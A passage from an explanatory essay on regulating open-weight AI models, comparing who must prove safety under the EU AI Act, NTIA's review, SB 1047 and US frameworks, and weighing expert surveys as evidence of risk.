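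Officials have considered discouraging the *use* of some open models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports a proposal to require American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. This could reduce sales of those models and dependence on foreign suppliers, but attackers would be unlikely to disclose which model they had used. The government had not restricted the Chinese developers.

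### Who loses under each rule

The rules put the burden of persuasion in different places, and sometimes divide it between two decisions about the same model.

| Rule | Who has to persuade | What they have to show | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in the 2023 survey | The developer | Release is "sufficiently safe" | The weights stay private |
| NTIA's recommendation | The government | Risks have risen enough to justify a restriction | The developer may publish |
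| EU AI Act, classification above 10²⁵ operations | The developer | The model poses no systemic risk | The model keeps its classification and the extra duties |
| EU AI Act, restriction of a model | The Commission | A restriction is necessary and appropriate | The developer may publish if it meets its duties |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The attorney general, in court | The developer published despite an unreasonable risk | The state probably loses |
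| US framework, closed models | Nobody in law; in practice, probably the developer | Unpublished | The launch may wait for officials' approval |
| US framework, open models | Nobody, as reported | Nothing | The developer may publish |

Of these, only the experts' statement would keep weights private because the evidence was inconclusive, and it has no legal force. Lawmakers and officials have been more willing to require developers to test and report than to prove safety before publishing. In the United States in 2026, only closed models faced the stricter treatment, even though officials could have restricted them later more easily than open models, which nobody can recall.

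Legal powers and politics account for much of this pattern. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, six months after NTIA had used it to recommend continued monitoring. No test result prompted the revocation. The exemption of August 2026 followed a campaign by companies that feared restrictions on Chinese models. Advocates of openness can cite NTIA's review to show that a government agency that studied the question closely in 2024 did not think it had grounds for a restriction. The review does not show that weights released in 2026 are safe, and NTIA wrote that it offered relatively little insight into future releases.

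Supporters of precaution face the same limit. A model above the European threshold has used a lot of computing power, and its developer has not persuaded the Commission that it is harmless, but nobody has necessarily found that it can help with a weapon. Likewise, the 84.3 percent in the 2023 survey is the share of 51 selected people who endorsed a rule.

Expert opinion is more useful as evidence of risk when people predict something that others can check. For example, the panel that forecast the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much the 2025 models would help them. No trial could similarly test the 2023 survey respondents' views on who should carry the burden of proof.
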